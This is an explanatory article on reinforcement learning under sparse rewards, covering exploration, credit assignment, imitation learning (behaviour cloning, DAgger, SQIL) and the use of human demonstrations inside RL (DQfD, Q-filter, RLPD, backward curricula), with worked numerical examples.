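# Learning from human guidance when rewards are rare: demonstrations, corrections and questions to people

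## Why rare rewards defeat trial and error, and what a person can add

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a way of training a computer program by trial and error. The program, called the agent, takes actions, sometimes receives a number called a reward, and gradually makes the rewarded actions more likely. Engineers have used RL to train programs that play video games and Go, and programs that control robots. It works only if rewards arrive often enough to learn from, and in many tasks they do not. For example, a robot learning to insert a plug may get a reward of 1 when the plug is fully inserted and 0 until then. Such a reward is called sparse because it is zero on almost every step and informative only at rare events, usually final success. An agent that starts with no knowledge of the task may never receive a nonzero reward.

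A person who understands the task can supply some of the missing information by demonstrating the task, taking over when the agent goes wrong, judging what it did, or answering its questions. Most methods of this kind add this guidance to RL, whereas pure RL uses only the task's own reward.

### A walk along a cliff

Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, introduced a toy problem called the Blind Cliffwalk that is small enough to work through by hand. An agent has to pass N positions along a cliff edge. At each position it chooses between two buttons, one that moves it forward and one that sends it over the edge and ends the attempt. The safe button varies from position to position with no pattern. The agent gets a reward of 1 after N safe presses in a row and 0 at every other step.

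The agent's position is its state, the information about its situation that it can use to choose an action. Its policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into a probability for each action. Outside toy problems, the policy is usually a neural network. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Most algorithms multiply a reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step of delay, so that distant rewards count for less.

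If the agent starts by pressing buttons at random, the chance of N safe presses in a row is 2^−N, so it needs about 2^N attempts to see one reward. For N = 20, that is 1,048,576. Most attempts are short, since half end at the first step and a quarter at the second. *Prioritized Sequence Experience Replay* (2019) filled an agent's memory by playing out every possible sequence once, which takes 2^(N+1) − 2 steps, or about 2.1 million for N = 20. With ten more positions, it would take about two billion.

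The agent learns nothing during all those failures because of what RL algorithms estimate. The value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its current policy. Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a first and then follows the policy. The difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is the advantage, which measures how much better that action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. Training pushes the policy towards actions with positive advantage. For the random policy on the cliff, ignoring γ, a state with k safe presses still to make has a value of 2^−k. The safe button has a Q of 2^−(k−1) and the fatal one a Q of 0, so the advantage of the safe button is 2^−k. This advantage is one half at the last position but only about one in a million at the first of twenty.

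The agent does not know these numbers and has to estimate them. A common procedure starts every estimate at zero and corrects it by the prediction error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward just received and s′ the next state. On a failed attempt every term is zero, so the correction is zero too. After half a million failures the policy is still pressing buttons at random. (A person would solve this puzzle in at most twenty falls, by remembering which button was fatal at each position. The standard learner makes no use of that, because a fall pays 0 and so does a safe step.)

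Whitehead (1991) proved a more general version of the result. An agent whose estimates all start at zero moves at random until it first reaches the goal. If a random move is more likely to lead away from the goal than towards it, the expected search time grows at least exponentially with the depth of the space. Even with a 55 to 45 split between moves away from the goal and moves towards it, Whitehead's calculated search times very quickly became unmanageable as depth increased. Whitehead's example was a robot trying to build an engine by fitting parts together at random.

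The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* is the standard full-size example of rare rewards. To reach the first reward, a key, the player has to get down a ladder, down a rope, down a second ladder, over a rolling skull and up a third ladder. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) express the chance of getting the key as the product of the chances of completing each of these five actions, and report that random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. The route to the key takes only about 300 frames, according to *Paused Agent Replay Refresh* (2022). To finish the first level, the player has to visit at least 15 of its 24 rooms and collect three of its four keys (*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, 2026).

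### Finding a reward and crediting the right actions

A sparse reward causes two separate difficulties. The agent has to find a success at all, which is the problem of exploration. Then it has to work out which of the many actions before the success were responsible, which is the problem of credit assignment. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the division with a room in which the agent must pick up a key to open a door with a reward behind it. Getting through the door the first time, by luck, is part of exploration. Learning that the key mattered and the detour around the table didn't is part of credit assignment. Credit assignment is a severe problem in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to keep two keys unused until the third-to-last room of the level, so the harm from using a key too early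 appears many rooms later.

Suppose the agent finally makes it across the cliff. With the update rule above, this first success changes only the estimate for the last position. The reward then affects earlier positions one update at a time, and for each update the agent must see the successful steps again. Waiting for more lucky crossings would take far too long, so many agents keep a replay buffer, a store of past steps from which they repeatedly draw training examples. Even so, the twenty useful steps lie among some two million useless ones. Schaul and colleagues describe a typical buffer that held only the latest million steps, and on this cliff such a buffer would often contain no success. They found that replaying the most surprising steps first cut the number of updates by orders of magnitude. Their experiment began with a success already in the buffer, so the gain was entirely in credit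 assignment.

Replay also requires off-policy learning, which means learning from experience that some other policy produced. That policy can be an older version of the agent or a human player, so an agent can learn from recorded human play even if it has never played that way itself.

### Remedies that need no teacher

The oldest remedy is to reward the agent for partial progress, which is called reward shaping. On the cliff, a small reward for each safe step would solve the problem quickly. But poorly chosen rewards can create new problems. One agent, learning to ride a bicycle to a goal, rode in a loop instead because it collected the extra reward again on every lap. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′)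 − Φ(s) to the reward for each move. Ignoring γ, these additions sum to zero around any loop, so the agent gains nothing extra by circling. Any other form of addition can change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the task. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful robotics projects have used simpler hand-made rewards without this guarantee. With either method, someone has to know beforehand what progress looks like and express it as a formula. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, cite a brick-stacking robot whose designers had to balance five fairly complicated terms in the reward formula.

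Another approach rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. The simplest bonus shrinks each time the agent visits a state, for instance as 1/√n after n visits. Exact counts are useless in *Montezuma's Revenge* because almost no screen repeats, so the agent in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) used an estimate of the count. After 50 million frames it had seen 15 rooms, compared with two for the same agent without the bonus. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained one network to predict the output of a second, fixed network with random weights. Predictions are poor on unfamiliar screens, so the prediction error can serve as the bonus. Without demonstrations, their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally finished the level.

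Most of their runs used about two billion frames of experience, roughly a year of continuous play at the game's normal speed, which is feasible in a simulator but impractical on a robot. Novelty can also mislead an agent. If it seeks out whatever it cannot predict, it may stay in front of a television showing static. The random-network bonus avoids that trap, but *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes other novelty bonuses that waste large numbers of samples on random or uninformative states. Some games also remained hard. When *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) introduced a new search method, the Atari game *Pitfall!*, with random repeats of the player's actions, was still largely unsolved without demonstrations or built-in knowledge of the game.

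The third remedy is to relabel failures. A robot that pushes a box to the wrong spot has still shown how to push a box to that spot. Andrychowicz and colleagues stored each attempt in the replay buffer with its original goal, and again as though the box's final position had been the goal. They tested the idea on a puzzle in which the agent flips one bit at a time to match a random target string. A standard learner solved strings of up to 13 bits, and relabelling raised that to 50. The method needs a policy that takes the goal as an input, an off-policy algorithm, and a way to tell which goal any state satisfies. Where these are available, relabelling can replace reward shaping. In *RoboBallet* (2025), a system for planning the movements of several robot arms, it did about as well as a carefully tuned shaped reward. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) describes how researchers now also apply it to failed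 runs of language-model agents.

It does not always remove the need for help, at least at first. On a task that involved lifting the box, Andrychowicz and colleagues had no success until they started half the training episodes from a recorded state with the box already in the gripper. They later found that placing some of the goals on the table would have worked instead.

### What a person can supply

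Human input comes in five main kinds, and they ask different things of the person.

| Human input | What the person does | What it costs the person |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Performs the task while the system records it | Skill at the task, a workable set of controls, and the full length of the task for each recording |
| Correction | Watches the policy act and takes over for a stretch when it goes wrong | Steady attention, and the skill to recover from a bad position |
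| Success label or score | Marks an attempt as a success or failure, or grades it | A look at the result; much more if every step needs a grade |
| Comparison | Says which of two pieces of behaviour is better | Time to view both, but no ability to perform the task |
| Answer to a question | Responds when the agent asks for an action or a judgement | Being available, and being interrupted |

A demonstration directly helps the agent find a reward. One recorded crossing of the 20-position cliff adds to the buffer a success that random play would take about a million attempts to produce. A demonstration helps less with assigning credit, because the recording does not mark which of the person's actions mattered. The person may need only modest skill if the tools are good. Salimans and Chen, who describe themselves as novices at *Montezuma's Revenge*, recorded about 15 minutes of play with software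 that let them rewind their mistakes, then started the agent's practice from points in the recording.

Corrections help with both difficulties. A person takes over and gets the agent past the point where it always fails, and the timing of the takeover shows roughly where the policy went wrong.

Labels from a person are indispensable where no sensor can detect success, but marking a thousand failures as failures gives the learner no more information than a reward of zero would. Grading individual steps is more informative because it shows the agent which action was at fault. Whitehead analysed a critic who sees each action and sometimes says at once whether it was right. With such a critic, search time grows at most in proportion to the number of states, and in inverse proportion to how often the critic speaks. A critic who comments on one step in ten makes that limit ten times longer, but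 search time still does not grow exponentially. The proof assumes that every action can be undone and that the critic is always correct. Poor feedback misleads the learner, so a critic has to be both skilled and attentive, while a role model whom the learner only watches needs just the skill.

Unlike labels, comparisons can rank two failures. Two random attempts at a long cliff end at the same position about a third of the time. Otherwise, one gets further, and a person can say which, long before any attempt succeeds. These judgements guide the search only coarsely, because each covers a whole stretch of behaviour and doesn't identify which action made the difference.

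How useful an answer is depends on the question. If the agent asks which button is safe at each new position, twenty answers get it across the cliff, and it also learns which actions deserve credit for the success. It gets only a success label if it just asks whether it has succeeded.

### Checking whether the policy needs help

Before recruiting anyone, it is worth running the current policy unaided for a few hundred attempts and counting the successes. A policy that succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts needs about 1/p attempts per success, and multiplying that by the duration of one attempt gives the average time per success. If all M attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/M, at 95 per cent confidence, so 300 straight failures exclude only rates above about 1 per cent.

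Whether a given rate is tolerable depends on how fast the system can take steps. A simulator that runs 10,000 steps a second completes the 2.1 million steps of the 20-position cliff in three and a half minutes, while a robot that makes one move a second would need 24 days.

How often an agent reaches a reward also depends on its policy, so a task that once seemed hopeless may no longer be. A player pressing keys at random would almost never finish *Minecraft*, which takes a long chain of dependent steps across three worlds. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents built on a large pretrained model a single instruction, to defeat the game's final dragon. The agents did it in a little over 27 hours, after 605 deaths and with no human intervention. They wrote and debugged their own programs from the start rather than searching blindly.

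No one knows how often an agent must succeed before pure RL can manage alone. Pignatelli and colleagues call this minimum rate a fundamental open question, and note that several standard algorithms struggle to learn from a few isolated successes. The number of successes still helps to decide what to ask a person for. If there are none, the agent needs someone to guide it to one, through a demonstration, a correction or an answer about what to do next. If there are some but the policy still does not improve, better replay or a person's judgement of the individual steps may help more than further successes.

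## Collecting demonstrations and training a first policy by imitation

A demonstration records the state and the person's action at every step of the task. From several such recordings, a designer can train a policy to act as the person did, which is imitation learning. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, is ordinary supervised learning, with the recorded state as the input and the recorded action as the correct answer. Training adjusts the policy's parameters θ to make this loss as small as possible:

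L(θ) = −Σ log π_θ(a | s)

The sum runs over all recorded steps, and π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the person's action. An action with a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.99 adds only 0.01. The formula does not include the task's reward.

On the 20-position cliff, one recorded crossing supplies an example for each position. A policy that gives each safe button a probability of 0.99 gets across in 0.99^20, or about 82 per cent, of its attempts. Cloning is this easy because the cliff has no states beyond those on the demonstrator's path. In most tasks, the attempt continues after a slip, but in a state the demonstration didn't cover.

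### How small errors compound

When a policy trained by imitation lets a car drift slightly to the left, it gets a view of the road that is missing from the demonstrations, because the demonstrator stayed in the middle of the lane. The policy is then more likely to err again and drift further. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, saw this in a policy trained to imitate a planning program playing *Super Mario Bros.* Mario often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so no demonstration covered standing right next to one, and more demonstrations of the same kind did not help.

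Suppose a task has T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and the clone departs from the expert's action at rate ε in states that the expert visits. Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier that the clone's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most εT², because there are T chances to make a first mistake and each can spoil up to T steps. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, this bound is 10, and doubling the length of the task raises it to 40. The bound is a worst case; if the first mistake ruins every step from then on and mistakes are independent, the expected extra cost over 100 steps is about 4.9.

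The worst-case loss is smaller when the reward is sparse. If the only reward is 1 for final success, one trial can lose at most 1, so the clone's success rate falls short of the expert's by at most the clone's chance of making any mistake. With a 0.1 per cent chance of a mistake at each step, that chance is 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5 per cent, over 100 steps and 63 per cent over 1,000 steps.

### DAgger: labels for the learner's own states

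The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It collects the missing examples in rounds:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run that policy and record the states it reaches, including those that follow its mistakes.
3. Have the expert label each of these states with the action the expert would have taken.
4. Add the labelled states to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
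5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the policy that does best in validation.

One test of DAgger used a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track, with a human expert supplying the steering. Cloning did not improve with more laps from the expert, because most laps were very similar and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, each round added one lap of about 1,000 labelled images. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off, and after fifteen it did not fall at all.

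The theory explains why labels on the learner's own states help. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. A policy that errs at rate ε in the states it reaches itself has an extra cost of at most uTε. (The guarantee for DAgger as a whole adds a constant.) If the expert could recover from any mistake with at most 5 added to the total cost, the limit in the example would be 5 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.5 instead of 10. If the expert cannot recover from a mistake, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. The comparison also assumes the same ε in both cases, although the DAgger policy has to be accurate over a wider range of states.

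DAgger needs an expert throughout training, who must name the right action while someone or something else is in control. People find this awkward, and many later systems have the person take over control instead.

### When cloning alone is enough

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that cloning with the logarithmic loss given above can avoid the quadratic growth, which researchers had for years taken as evidence that cloning scales badly to long tasks. With n demonstrations, the paper's bound on the expected loss of reward is 8R·log(2|Π|/δ)/n, which holds with probability 1 − δ and does not include the length of the task. Here R is the largest possible total reward and |Π| is the number of policies that training could choose from.

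Their proof counts whole trials instead of steps. Until the clone first departs from the expert, both visit the same states, so the chance of a departure is the same whether the expert or the clone is acting. Good imitation on the expert's recordings therefore carries over to the clone's own trials. The result depends on four conditions:

- Training can represent the expert's policy exactly. If it can't, the leftover error may again grow with the length of the task.
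- The policy uses the same parameters at every step, as neural-network policies normally do. Learning a separate rule for each step brings back a factor of T.
- The total reward stays bounded as the task gets longer, as it does when only final success pays. If every step can pay, the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to T, which is still better than T².
- The expert always takes the same action in the same state. With an expert who varies, the error shrinks more slowly, as 1/√n, and quadratic growth can return when every step pays.

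Foster and colleagues also proved that, under these conditions, no method that queries the expert during training can improve on cloning for every set of policies. Querying can still help in some cases, such as when the expert's behaviour is hard to copy but mistakes are easy to correct. The kart experiment probably did not meet the first condition, because its controller was a simple linear function of a 25 × 19-pixel image.

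Robots raise a further difficulty because their actions are continuous quantities, such as joint angles, which a clone never matches exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proved that the error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in smooth and stable systems. This is also a worst case, and Foster and colleagues found that longer trials made little difference in a simulated walking task with continuous actions. To limit the error, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proposes having the policy commit to several actions at a time or having the collector deliberately record a wider range of states.

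### What to record

The number of demonstrations needed depends on the task and on what the policy has already learned. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained a low-cost arm to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket while ignoring two red ones. A policy trained from scratch succeeded in 1 of 40 trials with 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 with 100. A model already trained on a large collection of robot data succeeded in 16 of 40 with 12 demonstrations and 28 of 40 with 25, then stayed near 70 per cent with more. That plateau may not be a real ceiling, because Cowling kept the number of training steps fixed, so training used each frame about 17 times less often with 200 demonstrations than with 12.

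In *The Curse of Precision* (2026), the failure rate on three manipulation tasks fell as a power of the number of demonstrations, so halving the failure rate always meant multiplying the number of demonstrations by the same factor. The number needed for a given success rate rose steeply with the precision the task required.

Once a setting has enough recordings, adding a new setting helps more than recording again in the old one. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) drew on more than 40,000 demonstrations and recommends about 50 in each of 32 environments, with a different object in each. Four people collected enough demonstrations for two new tasks in an afternoon, and the resulting policies succeeded in about 90 per cent of trials in unfamiliar places. Variety in how the demonstrator moves can help or hurt. In *Geometric Entropy* (2026), success first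 rose and then fell as the demonstrated paths became more varied, and more consistent paths worked better with larger datasets. A large dataset already covers many starting positions, so extra variety mostly adds conflicting actions for the same situation.

Combining demonstrations from several people can also make a policy less successful, because their habits conflict. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, compared 200 recordings by one experienced operator with 300 by six operators of mixed skill. On a task called Square, in which a simulated arm places a nut on a rod, training on the smaller set gave 84 per cent success and training on the larger one gave 78 per cent. They also added 100 demonstrations by inexperienced operators to 100 by experienced ones. Success rose from 66 to 73 per cent for a policy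 with a memory of recent steps, but fell from 59 to 47 per cent for one that saw only the current state.

In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) used the same recordings to calculate how many demonstrations from inexperienced operators would match those from experienced ones. On Square, a team would need 1.55 times as many. Much of the difference was due to speed, since the ratio fell to 1.11 when the policies had 100 seconds to finish instead of 25. With more time on a second task, however, it fell only from 1.88 to 1.61. An equal mixture of demonstrations from the two groups needed 13 per cent more demonstrations than their separate values predicted. Even pooling demonstrations from two experienced operators lowered success in a test with 40 demonstrations. One skilled and consistent demonstrator is therefore a sensible default for a first policy on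 a narrow task. Inexperienced operators also take longer to record each attempt, so Guo and colleagues calculate that hiring them for Square saves money only if they are paid less than a third of the experienced operators' hourly rate.

Collectors also have to decide what to do with failed demonstrations. Mandlekar and colleagues had one operator move a can between bins, recording a success and a deliberate failure from each of 100 starting positions. A policy cloned from both sets succeeded 70 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for one cloned from 100 successful recordings by two experienced operators. Cloning treats every recorded action as correct, so failures are best kept in a separate, labelled file. They may still be useful to a method that uses rewards, although the standard methods of that kind did worse than cloning in this test.

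Successful recordings need checking too. Cowling's demonstrations began with a pause, typically 2.8 seconds, before the operator moved. One type of policy copied the pause and rarely started moving until Cowling trimmed the pauses from the data.

### Turning demonstrations into a reward

Demonstrations can also supply a reward, which lets the agent use RL to learn to return to familiar states without an expert labelling anything. Earlier methods trained a second network to work out the reward, often by distinguishing the expert's behaviour from the agent's. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), in *SQIL*, found that two constants can replace this learned reward. Every demonstrated step gets a reward of 1 and every step the agent takes gets 0, whatever happens in the task. All the steps go into the replay buffer, and each training batch contains equal numbers of demonstrated steps and agent steps.

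The agent then learns Q by moving each estimate towards this target:

r + γ log Σ exp Q(s′, a′)

The sum covers the actions available in the next state s′, and the logarithm works as a softened maximum. Demonstrated actions get high values because they earn a reward of 1. The agent's own steps earn a reward of 0, but a step still gets a high value if it leads to a state from which the agent can rejoin the demonstrations. Cloning has no such mechanism because it doesn't use information about where actions lead.

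Reddy and colleagues tested this in a car-racing game by starting the car at right angles to the road, a position that no demonstration contained. The clone tended to drive straight into the grass and scored −45, while SQIL turned back onto the road and scored 375. The expert scored 480. From the normal starting position, the two methods did about equally well, with 698 for the clone and 704 for SQIL.

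Unlike cloning, SQIL needs a lot of practice in the environment. Its reward also weakens as the agent improves, because more of the agent's good steps are stored with a reward of 0. Drawing half of every batch from the demonstrations limits this effect, and Reddy and colleagues advise stopping once the training error levels off. They had no proof that SQIL matches the expert, even with unlimited demonstrations.

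### Improving on the demonstrator

Cloning, DAgger and SQIL all train a policy to imitate the demonstrator, and none of them measures whether the task succeeded. A perfect clone reproduces the demonstrator's bad habits along with the good ones. Guo and colleagues trained policies on demonstrations from inexperienced operators, and these policies, like the operators, were slow even when they grasped the nut properly the first time. If an agent trained with SQIL found a quicker route, it would still receive a reward of 0 for those steps.

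A lower imitation loss does not guarantee more successes. Mandlekar and colleagues found that the version of a policy that best predicted held-out demonstrations had a success rate 10 to 100 per cent below that of the most successful version from the same training run.

More demonstrations may not make up for information that the policy cannot see. In *FetchMan*, Rayyan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to walk up to an object and grasp it, using demonstrations from a scripted controller. The cloned policy's success rate levelled off at a low value however many demonstrations they used, partly because the script relied on information that the policy lacked. RL with a single reward for success then raised the rate further. Their RL method compares eight attempts from the same starting point and learns nothing when all eight fail, so it had to start from a cloned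 policy that already succeeded some of the time.

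## Using demonstrations inside reinforcement learning

A cloned policy that sometimes succeeds gives RL some rewards to learn from. The demonstrations it was trained on remain useful during RL, because the agent can keep learning from the recorded steps and can start practising from the recorded situations. Designers have five main ways to use demonstrations during RL, and they often combine several.

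| Choice | What it requires | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a cloned policy with RL | A clone that already succeeds sometimes | The algorithm learns directly from the results of the policy's own attempts |
| Keep the demonstrations in the replay buffer | An off-policy algorithm and a reward for every recorded step | Practice is expensive and the recordings show the same task |
| Add an imitation loss | Recorded actions that the agent can also take | Demonstrations are few, and the agent drifts away from them or settles for partial success |
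| Start episodes from demonstrated states | A simulator that can restore a saved state | The task is long and its reward comes late |
| Let an imitator play the opening of each episode | A policy that at least reaches useful states | Nobody can restore a saved state, as on a physical robot |

### Why fine-tuning can destroy a good clone

Many RL algorithms train two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates Q, the expected return from an action. Training pushes the actor towards actions with high estimated Q. Cloning trains only the actor, so if fine-tuning begins with a new critic, its estimates are random. The first updates then push a competent actor in arbitrary directions, and it can lose its skill before the critic has learned anything.

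Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, had this problem when training a simulated robot arm to stack blocks. They recorded 100 demonstrations in virtual reality. A cloned policy built a two-block tower in 65 per cent of trials and a three-block tower in 1 per cent, and fine-tuning improved neither figure. The first round of updates erased the actor's training. Training the critic on recorded data beforehand did not help, because the critic had still seen none of the policy's own behaviour.

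Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, found the same decline. They pointed out that a value function needs examples of both good and bad behaviour, but successful demonstrations supply very few bad ones.

The drop is avoidable. Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating Behavior Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Improved Performance*, trained the actor and critic together on the demonstrations before any practice. They kept an imitation loss throughout and drew a quarter of every later batch from the demonstrations. Their policies moved from cloning to RL without getting worse, possibly because the continued imitation loss kept the actor close to the demonstrated behavior while the critic learned from new experience.

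Starting from a cloned policy is safer with algorithms that adjust the policy directly from the rewards of its own attempts, because they depend less on a critic. For example, the method that improved the cloned humanoid policy compared eight attempts with one another.

### DQfD: demonstrations that never leave the buffer

Deep Q-learning has no separate actor. One network estimates Q for every available action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. To imitate someone, such an agent has to give the person's action the highest Q. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, built their method, DQfD, around this idea:

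1. A person plays the game, and the system stores every step with its reward in the replay buffer.
2. The network trains on these demonstrations alone for 750,000 updates.
3. The agent starts to play and adds its own steps to the buffer. When the buffer is full, new steps overwrite the agent's oldest ones but never the demonstrations.
4. Training continues on a mixture of the two.

Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses. The one-step loss is the squared gap between Q(s, a) and the reward plus the discounted Q of the best next action. The ten-step loss does the same after adding up ten rewards, so news of a reward travels back ten steps in one update. A third loss penalises large network weights, which discourages the network from memorising a small set of recordings. The fourth, the margin loss, does the imitating, and it applies only to demonstrated steps:

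max over a of [Q(s, a) + l(a)] − Q(s, a_E)

Here a_E is the person's action, and the margin l(a) is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. Suppose the network gives the person's action a Q-value of 2.0 and two other actions 2.5 and 1.0. With the margin added, the three values are 2.0, 3.3 and 1.8. The largest is 3.3, so the loss is 3.3 − 2.0 = 1.3. Training raises the Q-value of the person's action and lowers that of the second action until the person's action leads by at least 0.8. The third action already trails by 1.0, which is more than the margin, so it doesn't add to the loss.

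Without this loss, pretraining goes wrong because the person never tried most of the possible actions, so no data limits the Q-values of those actions. The one-step loss uses the highest Q-value in the next state, and if that value is an overestimate, the error spreads back through all the earlier states.

DQfD also replays demonstrated steps more often than the agent's own. Each step's priority is the size of its last prediction error plus a constant. The constant is 1.0 for demonstrations and 0.001 for the agent's own steps. The chance of drawing a step is proportional to its priority raised to the power 0.4. When both prediction errors are zero, a demonstrated step is 1,000^0.4, or about 16, times as likely to be drawn as one of the agent's own. A large error on the agent's step narrows the gap. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall!*, the network used demonstrations more and more as training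 went on, probably because the agent kept reaching new screens where they were useful.

Hester and colleagues compared DQfD with pure RL and with pure imitation on 42 Atari games. Their player recorded between three and twelve episodes of each game. The scores below are averages over each method's best stretch of three million steps.

| Game | Best demonstration | DQfD | Pure RL | Pure imitation |
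|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 34,900 | 4,638 | 0.1 | 576 |
| *Private Eye* | 74,456 | 42,457 | 154 | 43,048 |
| *Pitfall!* | 47,821 | 57 | 0 | 183 |
| *Hero* | 99,320 | 105,929 | 22,290 | 5,903 |
| *Pong* | 0 | 10.7 | 16.7 | −20.4 |
| *Video Pinball* | 32,420 | 19,123 | 101,340 | 10,656 |

Over the first million steps, DQfD beat pure RL in 41 of the 42 games, and pure RL needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD finished ahead of pure imitation in 39 games and beat the best demonstration in 14. But pure RL finished ahead of DQfD in 22 games, often narrowly. Demonstrations saved a lot of early practice in almost every game, but they improved the final score substantially mainly in games where pure RL found few rewards. Continuing to imitate a mediocre player has little benefit when rewards are frequent and practice is easy to get.

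Hester and colleagues also tested a simpler agent whose buffer started out full of demonstrations, and another that mixed demonstrations into every batch but had no supervised loss. Both did much worse than the full method on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

### Imitating only where the demonstration looks better

An imitation loss that never switches off can hold back an agent that has found something better. Nair and colleagues' answer is the Q-filter, which applies the loss to a demonstrated step only if the critic prefers the person's action to the policy's:

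L = Σ ‖π(s_i) − a_i‖² · 1[Q(s_i, a_i) > Q(s_i, π(s_i))]

The first factor is the squared distance between the policy's action and the person's, and the second is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If the critic assigns a value of 0.6 to the person's action and 0.4 to the policy's, the step counts toward the loss. If practice later raises the value of the policy's action to 0.7, the step drops out of the loss but stays in the buffer as an example for RL.

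With this filter and relabelled failures, the arm built three-block towers in 99 per cent of trials, although it was rewarded only for a finished tower. Cloning succeeded in 1 per cent of trials, and relabelling without demonstrations never succeeded. The imitation loss contributed more than the filter did. Without the loss, the arm took about twice as long to learn to build three-block towers and never completed taller ones. It would place one more block and then stop, because another attempt risked knocking the tower over. Removing only the filter slowed learning for three-block towers and had mixed effects on taller ones.

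The filter depends on the critic's accuracy, so early in training it may discard good advice or keep bad advice. A designer with consistent, skilled demonstrations therefore has less reason to use it. It is best suited to clumsy demonstrations, like these. The demonstrators sometimes dropped blocks, and in a separate task, sliding a puck to a target, only 7 of their 100 attempts succeeded.

### Drawing half of every batch from the demonstrations

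Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) showed in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* that an agent can learn without pretraining or an imitation loss. Their method, RLPD (reinforcement learning with prior data), keeps the prior data and the agent's own experience in separate buffers and draws half of every training batch from each.

Suppose the demonstrations contain 2,500 steps and the robot has taken 50,000 of its own. A batch of 256 steps then includes 128 from each buffer, and this split stays the same as the robot practises. Each demonstrated step has about a 5.1 per cent chance of appearing in the batch and each robot step about 0.26 per cent, so a demonstrated step comes up 20 times as often. In a single merged buffer, only about 12 of the 256 steps would be demonstrations, and that number would shrink as the robot practised.

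Half-and-half sampling was unstable on its own. The critic has to estimate Q for actions that appear in neither buffer. If it overestimates, its next training targets rise too, and the estimates eventually diverge. To prevent this, Ball and colleagues used layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the critic to a fixed overall size. The critic's output then cannot exceed ‖w‖, the size of the weights in its last layer, even for actions in neither buffer. The policy can still try such actions. RLPD also trains ten critics instead of the usual two and makes many updates for each step of practice.

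In one test, the agent had to spin a pen, open a door and move a ball with a simulated hand, using sparse rewards and only 22 human demonstrations. RLPD did better than the best earlier method, but without layer normalisation it made no progress on any of the three tasks. The proportion of demonstrations mattered less, though one half gave the best compromise between speed, stability and final performance.

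A fixed proportion is easy to set up, but it treats every demonstrated step as equally useful. *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) criticises RLPD for this and chooses steps by their likely value to the current policy. However, Goecks and colleagues found that under sparse rewards, a fixed 25% share of demonstrations did better than prioritised replay, which samples more selectively.

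Demonstrations in a buffer can also hinder learning if they show a slightly different task. Guo, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement learning with Demonstrations from Mismatched Task under Sparse Reward*, gave a robot recordings of inserting a peg into one hole and trained it on holes with other shapes and positions. An agent that follows such recordings keeps failing, so its value estimates along the demonstrated path fall, and it learns to avoid the region where the goal is. The researchers instead estimated each state's value in the old task from the recordings and used it as the potential in reward shaping. The robot then receives some reward for moving along the old path, but the reward for inserting the peg still determines where it ends up. This outperformed the buffer method in their insertion tests.

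### Starting at the end and working backwards

The methods above all start each episode at the beginning of the task. Salimans and Chen used their recording of *Montezuma's Revenge* to choose where practice should begin:

1. Restore the game to a moment just before the end of the demonstration.
2. Let the agent play from there, and train it with ordinary RL on the game's score.
3. Compare each attempt with the person's score over the same stretch of the game.
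4. When at least 20 per cent of attempts equal or beat that score, move the starting point slightly earlier.
5. Repeat until the agent starts at the beginning of the game.

The agent first starts right in front of the first key and needs one jump to reach it. Later it starts halfway up the last ladder, then in front of the skull, then on the rope. At each stage it has to learn only a short new stretch before reaching a part it already knows.

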